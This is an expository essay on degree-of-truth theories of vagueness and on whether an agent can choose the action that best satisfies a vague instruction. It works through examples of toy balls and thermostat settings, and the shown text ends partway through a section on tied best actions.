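# Degrees of truth and maximizing the degree to which a vague intention is satisfied

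## What does it mean to satisfy an instruction to degree 0.7?

In the philosophy of language, a degree theory of vagueness holds that statements can be partly true. It replaces the two truth values of classical logic, true and false, with a scale from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true), and a statement about an unclear case falls somewhere in between. People give instructions in vague words, and if a statement can be true to degree 0.7, then presumably an action can satisfy an instruction to degree 0.7. An agent, human or machine, might then try to make that number as large as possible. Whether that is a sensible aim depends first on what the number means.

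A speaker in a playroom tells an agent, "Bring me a small red ball." The toy balls in the room are 4 to 20 centimetres across, and only three are serious candidates. The crimson ball is clearly red, but at 8 centimetres it is a borderline case of "small". The orange-red ball, at 4 centimetres, is clearly small, but people hesitate over whether to call it red. The rust-coloured ball, at 7 centimetres, is borderline on both counts. No ball is both clearly small and clearly red, so the agent has to bring one anyway or come back with nothing.

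"Small" and "red" are vague words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, most philosophers measure a word's vagueness by its borderline cases, to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Some cases are borderline only until somebody finds out more. In dim light, the agent might doubt whether the crimson ball is "red", and a lamp would remove the doubt. Philosophers are interested in the cases that no possible inquiry would settle. The agent can measure the ball to a tenth of a millimetre and be no closer to knowing whether it is "small". Charles Sanders Peirce, in a 1902 dictionary entry on "vague" that the encyclopedia quotes, attributed this kind of uncertainty to the fact that "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate".

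Context only partly settles what "small" means. Eight centimetres is large for a marble and tiny for a beach ball, so "small" here has to mean small for a toy ball, but toy balls have borderline cases too. Sometimes a contrast settles which object is meant. Kennedy, in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, notes that with two people in view, 1.75 and 1.5 metres in height, "the tall one" picks out the first, whether or not 1.75 metres would otherwise count as tall. "The small ball" would likewise pick out a 5-centimetre ball next to a 20-centimetre one. "A small red ball" doesn't supply such a contrast. The speaker also can't clarify it as she could an ambiguous instruction, by saying which sense of a word she had in mind. "Under nine centimetres" is not one of the senses of "small", and if she says it she has given a new instruction.

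Vague words also give rise to the sorites paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces to Eubulides in the fourth century BC and his puzzle about heaps. A ball 4 centimetres across is small. If a ball is small, then a ball a tenth of a millimetre wider is small too. Each step looks harmless, but repeating it enough times leads to the absurd conclusion that a ball the size of a house is small. Many degree theorists blame the repeated step, which they consider very nearly, but not completely, true.

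The standard mathematics for this comes from engineering. In *Fuzzy Sets*, Zadeh (1965) treated membership in a class as a matter of degree, using a membership function that gives each object a number from 0 to 1. For the class of numbers "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500, and called such a description "precise, albeit subjective". A membership function for "small" in the playroom could give 1 to any diameter *d* up to 5 centimetres, (15 − *d*)/10 to diameters between 5 and 15 centimetres, and 0 to anything from 15 centimetres upwards. The colour figures below are stipulated because no single measurement determines redness, which depends on hue, brightness and saturation together.

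| Ball | Diameter | Degree of "red" | Degree of "small" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimson | 8 cm | 1 | 0.7 |
| Orange-red | 4 cm | 0.6 | 1 |
| Rust | 7 cm | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Zadeh mentioned the link with truth only in a footnote, as one possible interpretation of his numbers, but later writers treat it as part of the theory. *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* (2023) describes fuzzy logic as equating the truth of "this ball is small" with the ball's degree of membership in the fuzzy set of small things, and *Annotation Uncertainty in the Context of Grammatical Change* (2021) gives the same reading. So "the crimson ball is small" is true to degree 0.7. The ball is red to degree 1, and under the standard rules for "and", a wholly true part doesn't change the other part's degree, so "the crimson ball is small and red" is also true to degree 0.7. The rust ball is neither fully small nor fully red,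 so its overall degree depends on which rule one adopts.

### From statements to intentions

An instruction is neither true nor false, so we need a way to connect it to a degree of truth. Philosophers use conditions of satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* presents as a generalization of truth. An assertion is satisfied if it is true, and an imperative is satisfied if the world comes to conform to it. Desires and intentions have such conditions too. *Desire satisfaction and its discontents* (Farokhi Kakesh 2023) defends the well-established view that a desire that *p* is satisfied if *p* obtains, and that nothing more is required. That view is all-or-nothing, but it extends easily to degrees. If *p* is true to some degree, a desire or intention that *p* is satisfied to the same degree. Suppose a speaker intends that the agent bring her a small red ball,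 and the agent brings the crimson one. If "the agent brought a small red ball" is true to degree 0.7, the action satisfies her intention to degree 0.7.

The statement mentions the agent because an instruction is carried out only if the agent brings about the result. Mikhail Kissine, discussing John Searle's theory of mental states, distinguishes desires from intentions in this way. A desire can be satisfied no matter how the thing that satisfies it came about. If a gust of wind rolled the crimson ball to the speaker's feet, her wish to have one would be satisfied to the same degree, but the agent would not have carried out the instruction.

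However, the figure of 0.7 for the crimson ball assumes that the speaker's words capture what she wants, and they may not. *Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown, 2019) describes Millie, who says truly that she wants to drink milk but doesn't drink the only milk in the house, which is spoiled. Grant and Phillips-Brown argue that people are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires, so if any milk would satisfy Millie's desire, she should be disposed to drink the spoiled milk, and she isn't. One could reply that she only ever wanted fresh milk. They answer that she is under no pressure to take back what she said, since it can be true both that she wants milk and that she wants fresh milk. Farokhi Kakesh defends the standard view against this sort of case. Whoever is right about desire, an agent who brings a tiny scarlet ball dripping with wet paint has made the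 words true to degree 1 and may well have let the speaker down.

Considering the speaker's intention instead of the words would not remove the vagueness either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness, citing Andrew Bacon, treats concepts rather than words as the primary bearers of vagueness. A speaker who wants a small ball usually has no particular diameter in mind.

### Five numbers that look like a degree of truth

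Of the other quantities that run from 0 to 1, the probability of an unknown fact is the easiest to confuse with a degree of truth. Suppose a sealed box holds either a clearly small, clearly red ball or a large blue one, and the agent puts the chance of the small red ball at 0.7. If the agent hands over the box, "the agent brought a small red ball" is true either to degree 1 or to degree 0, and opening the box will show which. With the crimson ball, there is no hidden fact to discover. Zadeh insisted on the difference from the start, calling the notion of a fuzzy set "completely nonstatistical in nature". Epistemicists would reject this contrast. They hold that vague words have sharp boundaries which nobody can locate, so a hidden fact does settle whether an 8-centimetre ball is small, and a 0.7 could measure only our ignorance of that fact.

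A rater's confidence that something is small is different from the degree to which it is small. A visitor who glimpses a marble rolling past the door may be only 70 per cent sure that it was small, because the glimpse was short, even though the marble is small to degree 1. Someone who has held and measured the crimson ball can be entirely confident that "small" fits it only in part. People confuse confidence with degree of truth because learning that a case is borderline tends to lower confidence. In the encyclopedia's example, a ferry owner who learns that the ferry is borderline seaworthy can no longer claim to know that it is seaworthy. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer proposed a special kind of partial belief for such cases, with rules that differ from those of probability.

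The degree of truth can also differ from the share of people who would say yes. If 70 out of 100 people call the crimson ball small, that might be because each of the 100 has a private cut-off and 70 of the cut-offs lie above 8 centimetres. But all 100 might agree that the ball is smallish and say "yes, small" if made to choose. The share would then be 1, and the degree of truth could still be 0.7.

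Some logicians have nonetheless defined a statement's degree of truth as the share of people who accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* describes a "voting semantics" of this kind. Without further restrictions, the shares behave as probabilities. They follow the familiar fuzzy rules only if each voter has a fixed level of scepticism and judges complex statements in line with it. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* similarly derives a degree of truth from a probability distribution over the subjective states that people may be in when they face the same objective situation. On that definition, the degrees of "red" and "small" do not determine the degree of "red and small". So the choice of definition matters for any instruction with more than one condition, even when two definitions give the same number for a single word.

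The fraction of a task that an agent has completed is easier to distinguish from the degree to which it has satisfied the instruction. Suppose the instruction is "Bring me ten red balls" and the agent brings seven, all of them completely red. It has done 70 per cent of the job, but "The agent brought ten red balls" is plainly false, not borderline. The speaker may much prefer seven balls to none, but that preference does not come from any vagueness in "ten". If the agent instead brings ten orange-red balls, it has brought the full number, but the balls are borderline cases of "red".

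Finally, a degree of truth can be confused with the underlying quantity, the measurable thing that a vague word depends on. For "small", that quantity is diameter. The crimson ball's diameter of 8 centimetres is 0.4 of the largest ball's, but that 0.4 is not a degree of truth, even though it lies between 0 and 1. In Zadeh's example, going from 10 to 100 multiplies the quantity by ten but multiplies the degree of "much greater than 1" by less than five. The degree reaches its maximum at 500, so it stays the same as the quantity grows further.

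### Degrees of a property and degrees of truth

Linguists also use the word "degree", mostly for the underlying quantity. LibreTexts' *Degrees* calls it the "magnitude" of a property, which "6ft" specifies in "6ft tall". In one standard analysis that Kennedy sets out, "tall" expresses a relation between a person and a height, which holds when the person is at least that tall. This relation isn't vague or partly true, since someone 1.80 metres tall either stands in it to 1.75 metres or does not. Comparatives are therefore precise, as they should be. The rust ball is smaller than the crimson ball because 7 is less than 8, even if it is doubtful whether either ball is small. Vagueness enters only with the plain form, "small", which needs a threshold that the context supplies but never fixes exactly.

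Kennedy gives evidence that the comparative "taller" can describe smaller differences in height than the plain form "tall" can. If Kim is 90 centimetres tall and Lee is 89.5, it is fine to say that Kim is taller than Lee but odd to say that Kim is tall compared to Lee.

All this leaves classical logic intact, so opponents of degrees of truth conclude that "Degrees of youth don't have to be degrees of truth", as *Tolerance and degrees of truth* (2022) puts it. One can accept that smallness comes in degrees, and measure it in centimetres, while holding that every statement about it is either true or not.

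Cintula, Grimau and colleagues (2022) compare the two traditions in *These degrees go to eleven*. Linguists' degrees handle comparatives and gradable but precise adjectives well. Fuzzy degrees offer a solution to the sorites paradox, but existing fuzzy theories have had trouble with comparatives. Suppose "smaller than" means "small to a higher degree of truth". A 2-centimetre ball and the 4-centimetre orange-red ball are both small to degree 1, so neither would be smaller than the other, which is absurd. Cintula and colleagues develop a new fuzzy theory meant to fix this while keeping the solution to the paradox, and they conclude that it is now up to the classical side to match it.

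This difference affects which ball the agent in the playroom looks for. If it ranks balls by the linguists' degree of smallness, a smaller ball is always better, so it should choose a bead if there is one. It has no reason to prefer the bead to a 4-centimetre ball if it ranks them by the degree of truth of "this ball is small".

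## Why hold that truth comes in degrees, and what do critics say?

The best-known reason to believe in degrees of truth is that they offer a way out of the sorites paradox. The paradox repeats the step that if a ball is small, so is one a tenth of a millimetre wider. In classical logic, anyone who rejects this step has to accept that some ball is small although the next one is not. Degree theorists avoid this by calling the step almost true. H. G. Wells had the idea in 1908, before there was a logic for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness quotes his complaint that even a chain of valid inferences leaves behind "a certain rubbing and marginal loss of objective truth".

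### How small losses add up

To measure that loss we need a rule for "if". The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz worked one out in the 1920s. Suppose A is true to degree *x* and B to degree *y*. If B is at least as true as A, "if A, then B" is true to degree 1. Otherwise its degree is 1 − (*x* − *y*), which falls short of 1 by the amount of truth lost in going from A to B. In the playroom, a ball of 8.00 centimetres is small to degree 0.700 and a ball of 8.01 centimetres to degree 0.699. "If the first ball is small, so is the second" is therefore true to degree 0.999. The thousand such conditionals between 5 and 15 centimetres are all true to that degree. Outside that range, neighbouring balls are small to the same degree, so the conditionals are wholly true.

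The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fuzzy logic describes one standard for a good inference from partly true premises, which is that the conclusion must be at least as true as the premises taken together. Łukasiewicz's logic combines the premises with a strict kind of "and". If two statements are true to degrees *x* and *y*, their joint degree is *x* + *y* − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The joint degree therefore falls short of 1 by the sum of the two statements' shortfalls, up to a maximum of 1.

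The 5-centimetre ball is small to degree 1 and the first step is true to degree 0.999, so the 5.01-centimetre ball is small to degree at least 0.999. The next step lowers this minimum to 0.998. After three hundred steps, at the 8-centimetre crimson ball, it is 0.7, and after a thousand, at 15 centimetres, it is 0. No single inference was bad, but the premises stopped supporting the conclusion long before the argument reached a ball the size of a house.

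In this logic, a general statement is only as true as its least true instance. The premise that any ball slightly wider than a small ball is also small is therefore true to degree 0.999, and its negation, that there is a sharp cut-off, is true to degree 0.001. This would explain why people accept the premise and resist a sharp cut-off. Treating 0.999 as 1 does no harm in a single step, and people seldom reason through a thousand such steps in a row.

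However, the result depends on the rule for "if", and logicians also use other rules. When B is less true than A, one rule gives the conditional degree *y*/*x* and another gives it *y*. A third keeps the classical reading of "if A, then B" as "not A, or B", where "not A" has degree 1 − *x* and "or" takes the larger of the two degrees. The table applies these rules to three pairs of neighbouring balls.

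| Degree of "if A, then B" when *y* is less than *x* | 8.00 to 8.01 cm | 10.00 to 10.01 cm | 14.99 to 15.00 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − (*x* − *y*) (Łukasiewicz) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| *y*/*x* | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0 |
| *y* | 0.699 | 0.499 | 0 |
| Larger of 1 − *x* and *y* | 0.699 | 0.5 | 0.999 |

Only Łukasiewicz's rule makes every step nearly true. If we divide *y* by *x*, the last step is wholly false, because it leads from a ball that is small to degree 0.001 to one that isn't small at all. A degree theorist who prefers division could switch to a membership function that approaches 0 without reaching it. The losses would then compound instead of adding up, and a thousand steps at 0.999 would still leave a degree of 0.37. Petr Hájek and Vilém Novák instead added a new expression to the logic, meaning "it is almost true that". The solution with Łukasiewicz's rule works, but someone who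 doubts that truth has degrees will want a reason for the rule besides the fact that it gives the desired answer.

### Smith's closeness principle

The philosopher Nicholas Smith starts from the nature of vagueness rather than from a rule for "if". In his 2008 book *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, he defines vague words by a principle he calls closeness. If two things are very similar in the respects that matter to a vague word, then statements applying the word to each are very similar in respect of truth. Balls with diameters of 8.00 and 8.01 centimetres are almost the same size, so "this ball is small" should be almost equally true of both.

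Fermüller (2010), reviewing Smith's book *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* under the same title, contrasts closeness with the stronger principle of tolerance, on which the two statements must be exactly alike in truth. Tolerance leads to the paradox because a thousand exact equalities make the last ball exactly as small as the first, which a thousand near-equalities do not. Smith thinks the paradox is so compelling because people who accept closeness will often act as if they believed in tolerance. He also adds to the definition the condition that a chain of closely similar things must lead from cases where the word applies to cases where it doesn't. Otherwise a precise word could satisfy closeness just because no two things near its boundary were similar enough to test it.

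Smith uses closeness to argue that truth comes in degrees. In a row of balls from 4 to 20 centimetres across, each a tenth of a millimetre wider than the last, "This ball is small" is true of the first and false of the last. If true and false are the only options, the statement must change from true to false between two neighbouring balls. The statements about those two balls then differ in truth as much as statements can, although the balls are practically the same. This violates closeness, so on Smith's definition "small" would not be vague. Adding a third truth value in the middle only replaces one abrupt change with two. Smith calls this the jolt problem, and he concludes that truth needs a whole range of intermediate degrees to get from 1 to 0 smoothly.

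Epistemicists, who accept that the line has a last small ball, will reject closeness from the start, because they deny that two statements can be nearly but not exactly alike in truth. Weatherson (2004) notes in *Three Objections to Smith on Vagueness* that Smith's definition implies that "small" isn't vague if epistemicists are right about it, which looks like begging the question. Fermüller defends Smith by arguing that the definition is the core of a theory, which should be judged as a whole against its rivals. This is fair, but it means that closeness can't serve as neutral evidence for degrees. Everyone can agree that it feels as if a tenth of a millimetre never makes the difference between a ball that is small and one that isn't, but epistemicists explain that feeling by our ignorance of where the boundary lies.

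Weatherson also describes a vague word that seems to violate closeness. Two friends have agreed to meet for lunch shortly after midday, and one of them is still waiting. "He's late" is vague because they never fixed a time, but she may well treat 12:15 as special. The half-minute around 12:15 then affects her more than the half-minute after 12:12:30. The degree of truth of "he's late" could jump from 0.6 to 0.8 at 12:15 without making "late" any less vague. Weatherson also objects that closeness applies only to words that describe things, although "very", "most" and maps can be vague too.

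These objections count more against closeness as a definition than against degrees of truth. Weatherson describes the lunch case in terms of degrees and believes a theory can include degrees of truth and keep classical logic. If the lunch case is sound, a membership function can have steps, and the straight line for "small" in the playroom is a simplification.

Cobreros and colleagues, in *Tolerance and degrees of truth*, dispute another part of Smith's argument. They compare his theory with one of their own that has only a few truth values, and argue that three are enough to capture the inferences that matter. Most linguists, according to Fermüller, would go further and call degrees of truth unnecessary. Two competent speakers who have measured the crimson ball may differ over whether to call it small, though neither has misunderstood the word. Linguists explain this difference by context,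 including what people have already said in the conversation.

Smith also wants to keep classical logic, but this creates a problem with "if". He counts a statement as good enough to reason from if its degree of truth is above 0.5, and good enough to assert if its degree is at least 0.5. A conclusion follows if it is good enough to assert whenever the premises are good enough to reason from. "The ball is small or it isn't" never falls below 0.5 under his rules, so it remains a logical truth. In a standard language, the valid arguments are exactly the classical ones. Fermüller points out that this is no longer so once the language contains Łukasiewicz's "if". Smith could instead read "if A, then B" as "not A, or B", but then the step from 10.00 to 10.01 centimetres is true only to degree 0.5, which is too low to count as "almost true".

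Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, another review of the book, doubts that this logic can guide belief. Smith holds that if we know a statement is half true, we should be 0.5 confident in it. By his rules, "the ball is small or it isn't" is only half true of a 10-centimetre ball, so we should be 0.5 confident in that too. But it is a logical truth, and we normally think we should be fully confident in logical truths.

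### What makes it 0.7 and not 0.71?

The crimson ball is small to degree 0.7 because the membership function in the playroom reaches 0 at 15 centimetres. If it reached 0 at 15.5 centimetres, the ball would be small to degree 0.71. It is hard to think of a fact about how people use "small" that would favour one function over the other.

The objection from artificial precision is that degree theorists set out to avoid one artificial line, between the small balls and the rest, and ended up with infinitely many, one for each degree. Mark Sainsbury wrote that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". Marra (2013), in *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness*, traces the phrase "artificial precision" to Susan Haack, who pointed out in 1979 that with fuzzy logic we no longer have to decide whether a man of 5 feet 10 inches is tall, but we do have to decide whether he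 is tall to degree 0.6 or 0.5. Michael Tye wrote of "the most incredible and refined precision", and Rosanna Keefe asked in 2000 what could determine that her coat is red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321.

A related worry concerns comparing how true statements are when they use different words. Fermüller imagines hearing that Peter is rather nice and rather small. Must one of these statements be truer than the other, unless they are exactly equally true? In the playroom, "the crimson ball is small" has degree 0.7 and "the orange-red ball is red" has degree 0.6. The first statement is truer according to these figures, but it isn't obvious that any fact about the balls or about English makes it truer.

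Hájek's answer was that fuzzy logic is the study of which inferences are sound, and that assigning degrees to particular statements is outside its scope. Marra agrees as far as logic is concerned. The puzzle arises only when someone claims that the degree of "he is tall" is exactly *r*, rather than that it has some degree or other. That is a very strong claim about what "tall" means and what the facts are, because it rules out every other degree. Marra nevertheless calls the objection genuine and thinks that any theory with numerical degrees needs a plausible response to it. Hájek's answer also wouldn't help the agent in the playroom, which needs to know something about the degrees of particular statements in order to maximize a degree.

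A more ambitious reply is that the numbers are features of a model. The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness illustrates this with a circle. A straight line is a bad model of a circle and a triangle is not much better, but the polygon gets closer to the circle as we add sides. Extending a bad model in this way can sometimes improve it, and we can use the polygon without believing that circles have corners. Similarly, a degree theorist can use numbers to describe how "small" gradually ceases to apply, without believing that the third decimal place corresponds to anything.

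The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we can check a polygon against the circle but have no separate measurement of how true "this ball is small" is. A circle 1 metre across has a circumference of about 3.1416 metres. A hexagon drawn inside it has a perimeter of 3 metres and a 96-sided polygon one of 3.141 metres, so the 96-sided polygon fits better. We can't tell in the same way whether one membership function fits better than another.

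A degree theorist also can't dismiss everything except the order of the degrees as a by-product. The solution to the sorites depends on 0.999 being close to 1, and Smith's principle depends on 0.700 being close to 0.699. If only the order were real, we could renumber the scale so that 0.700 became 0.9 and 0.699 became 0.1, turning a tiny loss of truth into a huge one. The degree theorist therefore has to say that some distances on the scale really are small, even if their exact sizes mean nothing.

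### Many acceptable membership functions

Smith takes formal models more literally than the circle analogy suggests. Williams describes him as holding that they literally describe how language relates to the world, and that things really have some properties by degrees. Smith still takes the objection about precision seriously, and in the 2008 book he grants that nothing could make "Bob is bald" true to degree 0.61 rather than 0.62. His answer, fuzzy plurivaluationism, keeps the membership functions but drops the assumption that a word has a single correct one. The way people use "small" rules out many functions, such as one that gives a 4-centimetre ball degree 0.2, but leaves a collection of acceptable ones.

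Suppose the acceptable functions for "small" all start to fall at 5 centimetres and reach 0 somewhere between 14 and 16. The crimson ball is then small to degree 0.67 on one function, 0.7 on another and 0.73 on a third, and there is no fact about which is right. Some claims still hold on every function, such as that the rust ball, at 7 centimetres, is small to a higher degree than the crimson one. Fermüller adds that this also removes the worry about Peter, because "Peter is nice" can be truer than "Peter is small" on one acceptable interpretation and less true on another. Such a reversal could be awkward for an agent choosing a ball.

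One could object that Smith still doesn't need degrees, because a collection of interpretations with sharp cut-offs, one at 7 centimetres, another at 7.1, and so on, could also deal with the missing facts. He replies that each of those interpretations would contain a sudden jump from true to false, whereas truth changes gradually in every member of his collection. On his view, degrees explain why "small" is vague, while the choice among functions is unsettled in a further way that isn't specific to vagueness. His reply depends heavily on closeness, so anyone who wasn't persuaded by that principle will probably prefer the sharp cut-offs.

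The collection of acceptable interpretations also needs a boundary. If a function that reaches 0 at 16 centimetres is acceptable, is one that reaches 0 at 16.1? Smith maintains that "acceptable interpretation" is not itself vague, though its boundary may fall in different places on different interpretations. Williams is sceptical, because semantics textbooks explain words using other ordinary words, most of which are vague, and a theorist who reasons about those in classical logic seems to rely on the logic that degree theorists wanted to revise. Williams thinks Smith's theory is stable and attractive in many ways but rejects its rules for compound statements, which make some outright contradictions partly true.

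### Edgington's verities

Dorothy Edgington also accepts degrees but wants different rules for them. She speaks of verities, which measure how close a statement is to clear truth. Decock and Douven (2017) say her central assumption is that verities have the formal structure of probabilities, though they are not probabilities of some hidden fact. According to *Verities and truth-values*, Edgington denies that the degrees are new truth values, and thinks that her account and the classical one describe the same phenomenon without competing. Her numbers can then be idealized measurements, which may be more exact than what they measure, so the charge of artificial precision is less of a problem for her than for other degree theorists.

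*Verities and truth-values* argues that this reconciliation fails, because classical semantics conflicts with plausible principles about how the two accounts should fit together. Decock and Douven raise a different problem, which is that Edgington doesn't explain where verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities. They try to explain both by deriving verities from how our concepts relate to one another, using a theory that represents concepts in a kind of space.

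Supervaluationism also offers a simpler way to get such numbers. Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine, hold that a vague statement is true only if it is true on every way of making its words completely precise. Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, instead weight each way of making the words precise by how well it fits the words' meaning. The degree of truth is the proportion of the total weight given to the ways on which the statement is true.

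If "small" has a thousand equally weighted possible cut-offs, at 5.00 centimetres, 5.01 centimetres and so on up to 14.99, the crimson ball is small on 700 of them, so "the crimson ball is small" again has degree 0.7. "If the 8.00-centimetre ball is small, so is the 8.01-centimetre ball" fails only on the cut-off at 8.00, so it has degree 0.999. So far, these degrees agree with Łukasiewicz's.

The general premise that all the steps hold has degree 0, because each of the thousand cut-offs makes one of the steps false. Łukasiewicz's logic gave it 0.999. Iacona and Iaquinto explain the pattern with a lottery of a thousand tickets. Each ticket holder is very likely to lose, but it doesn't follow that nobody will win. They adopt Edgington's principle that the conclusion of a valid argument can't fall short of 1 by more than the sum of the premises' shortfalls. A thousand shortfalls of 0.001 add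 up to 1, which is enough to allow a wholly false conclusion.

This treatment keeps classical logic and still makes each step nearly true, which Smith could not do with Łukasiewicz's "if". The drawback is that "there is a last small ball" is true to degree 1, because there is a last small ball on every cut-off, though which ball it is varies. Supervaluationists have long had to explain that they don't really mean there is a sharp boundary, and their critics have found this evasive. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, considers a similar comparison, with an author who believes every statement in her book but also believes, as she says in the preface, that some of them are wrong. Degrees of belief offer a natural explanation, but Keefe questions whether that is any reason to use degrees in the theory of vagueness too.

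### Ngo and Wentworth on vagueness and uncertainty

In 2024, a dispute began on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, over whether we need degrees of truth if we already have probabilities. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, criticized the Bayesian view that good reasoning consists in assigning probabilities to statements that are either true or false. He argued that many statements lie between true and false, such as "That dog is large", which is vague, and "The shop is 500 metres away", which may be roughly but not exactly true. Ngo did not propose adopting fuzzy logic wholesale, and he suspected that putting vagueness and approximation on a single scale was too simple.

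John Wentworth, who also works on AI, replied that degrees of truth miss what is interesting. People interpret "large" differently in different contexts, and a single number doesn't show which interpretation they mean. The error in "500 metres" is a number of metres rather than a degree of untruth. Wentworth proposed treating a statement's meaning as a latent variable, a quantity in the listener's model of the world that the listener has to infer because they can't observe it directly.

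Ngo asked about the claim "humanity will be extinct in 100 years" when the speaker has never considered whether people uploaded to computers would count as extinct. No fact about the speaker seems to settle whether they would. Wentworth answered that a latent variable can remain uncertain even when we know every physical fact. In his example, the usual statistical model of a gas, someone who knows every particle's velocity can estimate the temperature very precisely, but a little uncertainty remains that no further information could remove.

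The answer shows that probability theory can represent such a case, but not that the leftover number is a probability *of* anything. A degree theorist could accept Wentworth's arithmetic and call the result a verity. Edgington's theory already uses that arithmetic without assuming a hidden fact.

Ngo returned to the exchange about a year later and was not persuaded. He insisted that vagueness, unlike uncertainty, doesn't follow the laws of probability. In his example, "the Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and it implies by definition that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre. If we express the vagueness of the first statement as a probability of, say, 0.85, we must give the second a probability of at least 0.85, even though it is plainly false, since there are mountains.

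But the example is just as much a problem for fuzzy logic. If "the Earth is a sphere" is true to degree 0.85 and the definition to degree 1, Łukasiewicz's rules also require the conclusion to be true to at least degree 0.85. Wentworth could reply that "sphere" has a loose sense and a strict one, and that the definition fits only the strict one. The case is better evidence for Ngo's other thesis, that we should assess whole models of the world instead of single statements. A spherical model of the Earth may be very good for astronomy and useless for planning a ski trip. In the end, Ngo regretted opening with fuzzy truth values, thought most formal accounts of them were of little use, and said his main point had been about models.

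In 2026 Ngo looked for a way to quantify how true a model is. He started from Garrabrant induction, a method in which computer programs bet against one another on which mathematical statements will turn out to be provable. Programs that bet well grow rich, and Ngo considered whether a program's wealth could measure how true its picture of the world is. He found that it can't do so directly, because programs compete for wealth but not for truth. If the money behind a mostly true theory were divided among many slightly different versions of it, each version would be poorer but no less true.

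## Does "choose the action with the highest degree" pick out an action?

Bellman and Zadeh (1970), in *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment*, applied fuzzy sets, which Zadeh had introduced five years earlier, to decisions in which the goals or the constraints are vague. Their example of a vague constraint is "The cost of A should not be substantially higher than α", where α is a fixed amount. The actions that respect this constraint form a fuzzy set, because no sharp boundary separates them from the actions that don't. A vague goal is also a fuzzy set of actions. The decision is the intersection of all these sets, and a maximizing decision is an action with the highest degree of membership in that intersection.

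Suppose a speaker tells an agent to make a room warm without spending substantially more than £4 a day on heating. The possible actions are thermostat settings. The room is warm to degree 0 at 16°C, and the degree rises steadily to 1 at 21°C. Keeping the room at 16°C costs £3 a day, and each further degree Celsius adds 50 pence. The cost condition is satisfied to degree 1 up to £4 a day, falling steadily to degree 0 at £6. In Zadeh's original theory, the degree to which an action satisfies both conditions is the lower of the degrees to which it satisfies each.

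| Setting | Daily cost | "Warm" | "Not substantially higher than £4" | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18°C | £4.00 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 19°C | £4.50 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 20°C | £5.00 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 21°C | £5.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best of these four settings is 19°C. If the agent can choose any temperature, it should choose 19⅓°C, where both degrees are two thirds. The choice would be the same if the low bill were the goal and the warm room were the constraint.

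With a single condition, the agent needs only the order of the degrees. If the speaker in the playroom had asked only for a small ball, the agent would compare degrees of 0.7 for the crimson ball, 1 for the orange-red ball and 0.8 for the rust ball, and bring the orange-red one. Squaring the degrees gives 0.49, 1 and 0.64, and the orange-red ball still has the highest. Squaring is a relabelling, a change to the numbers on the scale that keeps their order and leaves 0 and 1 in place. No relabelling can change which action has the highest degree, since one action's new number exceeds another's exactly when its old number did.

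This makes the objection from artificial precision much weaker. The solution to the sorites paradox relied on distances along the scale, but the size of the difference between 0.7 and 0.71 doesn't matter to an agent that only ranks balls. Relabelling the degrees can matter when there are several conditions. Even with one condition, though, the order of the degrees may not single out an action.

### Instructions that no action satisfies best

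Zadeh's membership function for "much greater than 1" reached 1 at 500. Suppose we use 1 − 1/*n* instead, so that 10 has degree 0.9 and 100 has degree 0.99. A speaker says, "Name a number much greater than 1." If the agent names a million, a million and one would have a higher degree, and the same is true of any number it names. An agent that insisted on the highest degree would therefore name nothing, which satisfies the instruction to degree 0.

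There can be no action with the highest degree even when the options lie within a limited range. Suppose a speaker asks the agent to stop close to a line on the floor without touching it. Stopping *d* metres away satisfies the request to degree 1 − *d* for distances up to a metre, but touching the line satisfies it to degree 0. Stopping a centimetre away has degree 0.99 and stopping a millimetre away has degree 0.999, and for any stopping point short of the line there is a closer one with a higher degree.

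A highest degree always exists if there are finitely many options. With infinitely many, one still exists if the options form a range that includes both endpoints, such as all temperatures from 10°C to 30°C, and the membership function is continuous. The numbers don't form such a range because they have no upper end. In the case of the line, the function isn't continuous because the degree suddenly drops to 0 at the line.

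One way to fix this is to limit the options. If the agent has to write its number on a card with room for ten digits, it should write 9,999,999,999. The answer is definite, but it depends on the size of the card. An agent with a bigger card would have to write a bigger number, even though the speaker's intention was the same.

The agent could instead accept any action whose degree is within, say, 0.01 of the limit that the degrees approach, which would let it name any number from 100 upwards. But this brings back the problem of precision. If we square all the degrees, their order stays the same, but 100 now has degree 0.98 and the agent has to name at least 200. Which actions are close enough depends on distances along the scale, so someone has to choose both the scale and the tolerance.

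Zadeh's function, which reaches 1 at 500, avoids the problem by treating 500 and five million as equally good answers. That may well be right about what "much greater than 1" means, but it leaves the agent with infinitely many best answers.

### Many actions with the highest degree

"Warm" also has degree 1 over a range of temperatures. Suppose its degree rises from 0 at 16°C to 1 at 21°C, remains 1 up to 25°C, and then falls to 0 at 30°C, when the room is plainly hot. If cost doesn't matter and the thermostat moves in tenths of a degree, 41 settings make the room warm to degree 1. The rule "choose the action with the highest degree" excludes 20°C but gives no reason to choose 21°C over 24.3°C. Relabelling doesn't break the tie, because all 41 settings keep degree 1.

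An agent that maximized the underlying quantity, temperature, would have no trouble choosing, because it would turn the thermostat up as far as it goes. If that was 30°C, the room would be warm to degree 0. Thirty degrees is warmer than 25, but it is too hot to count as warm. Maximizing the degree of truth avoids this mistake, but it leaves the agent with a range of settings to choose from.

Whether this happens depends on the shape of the membership function.

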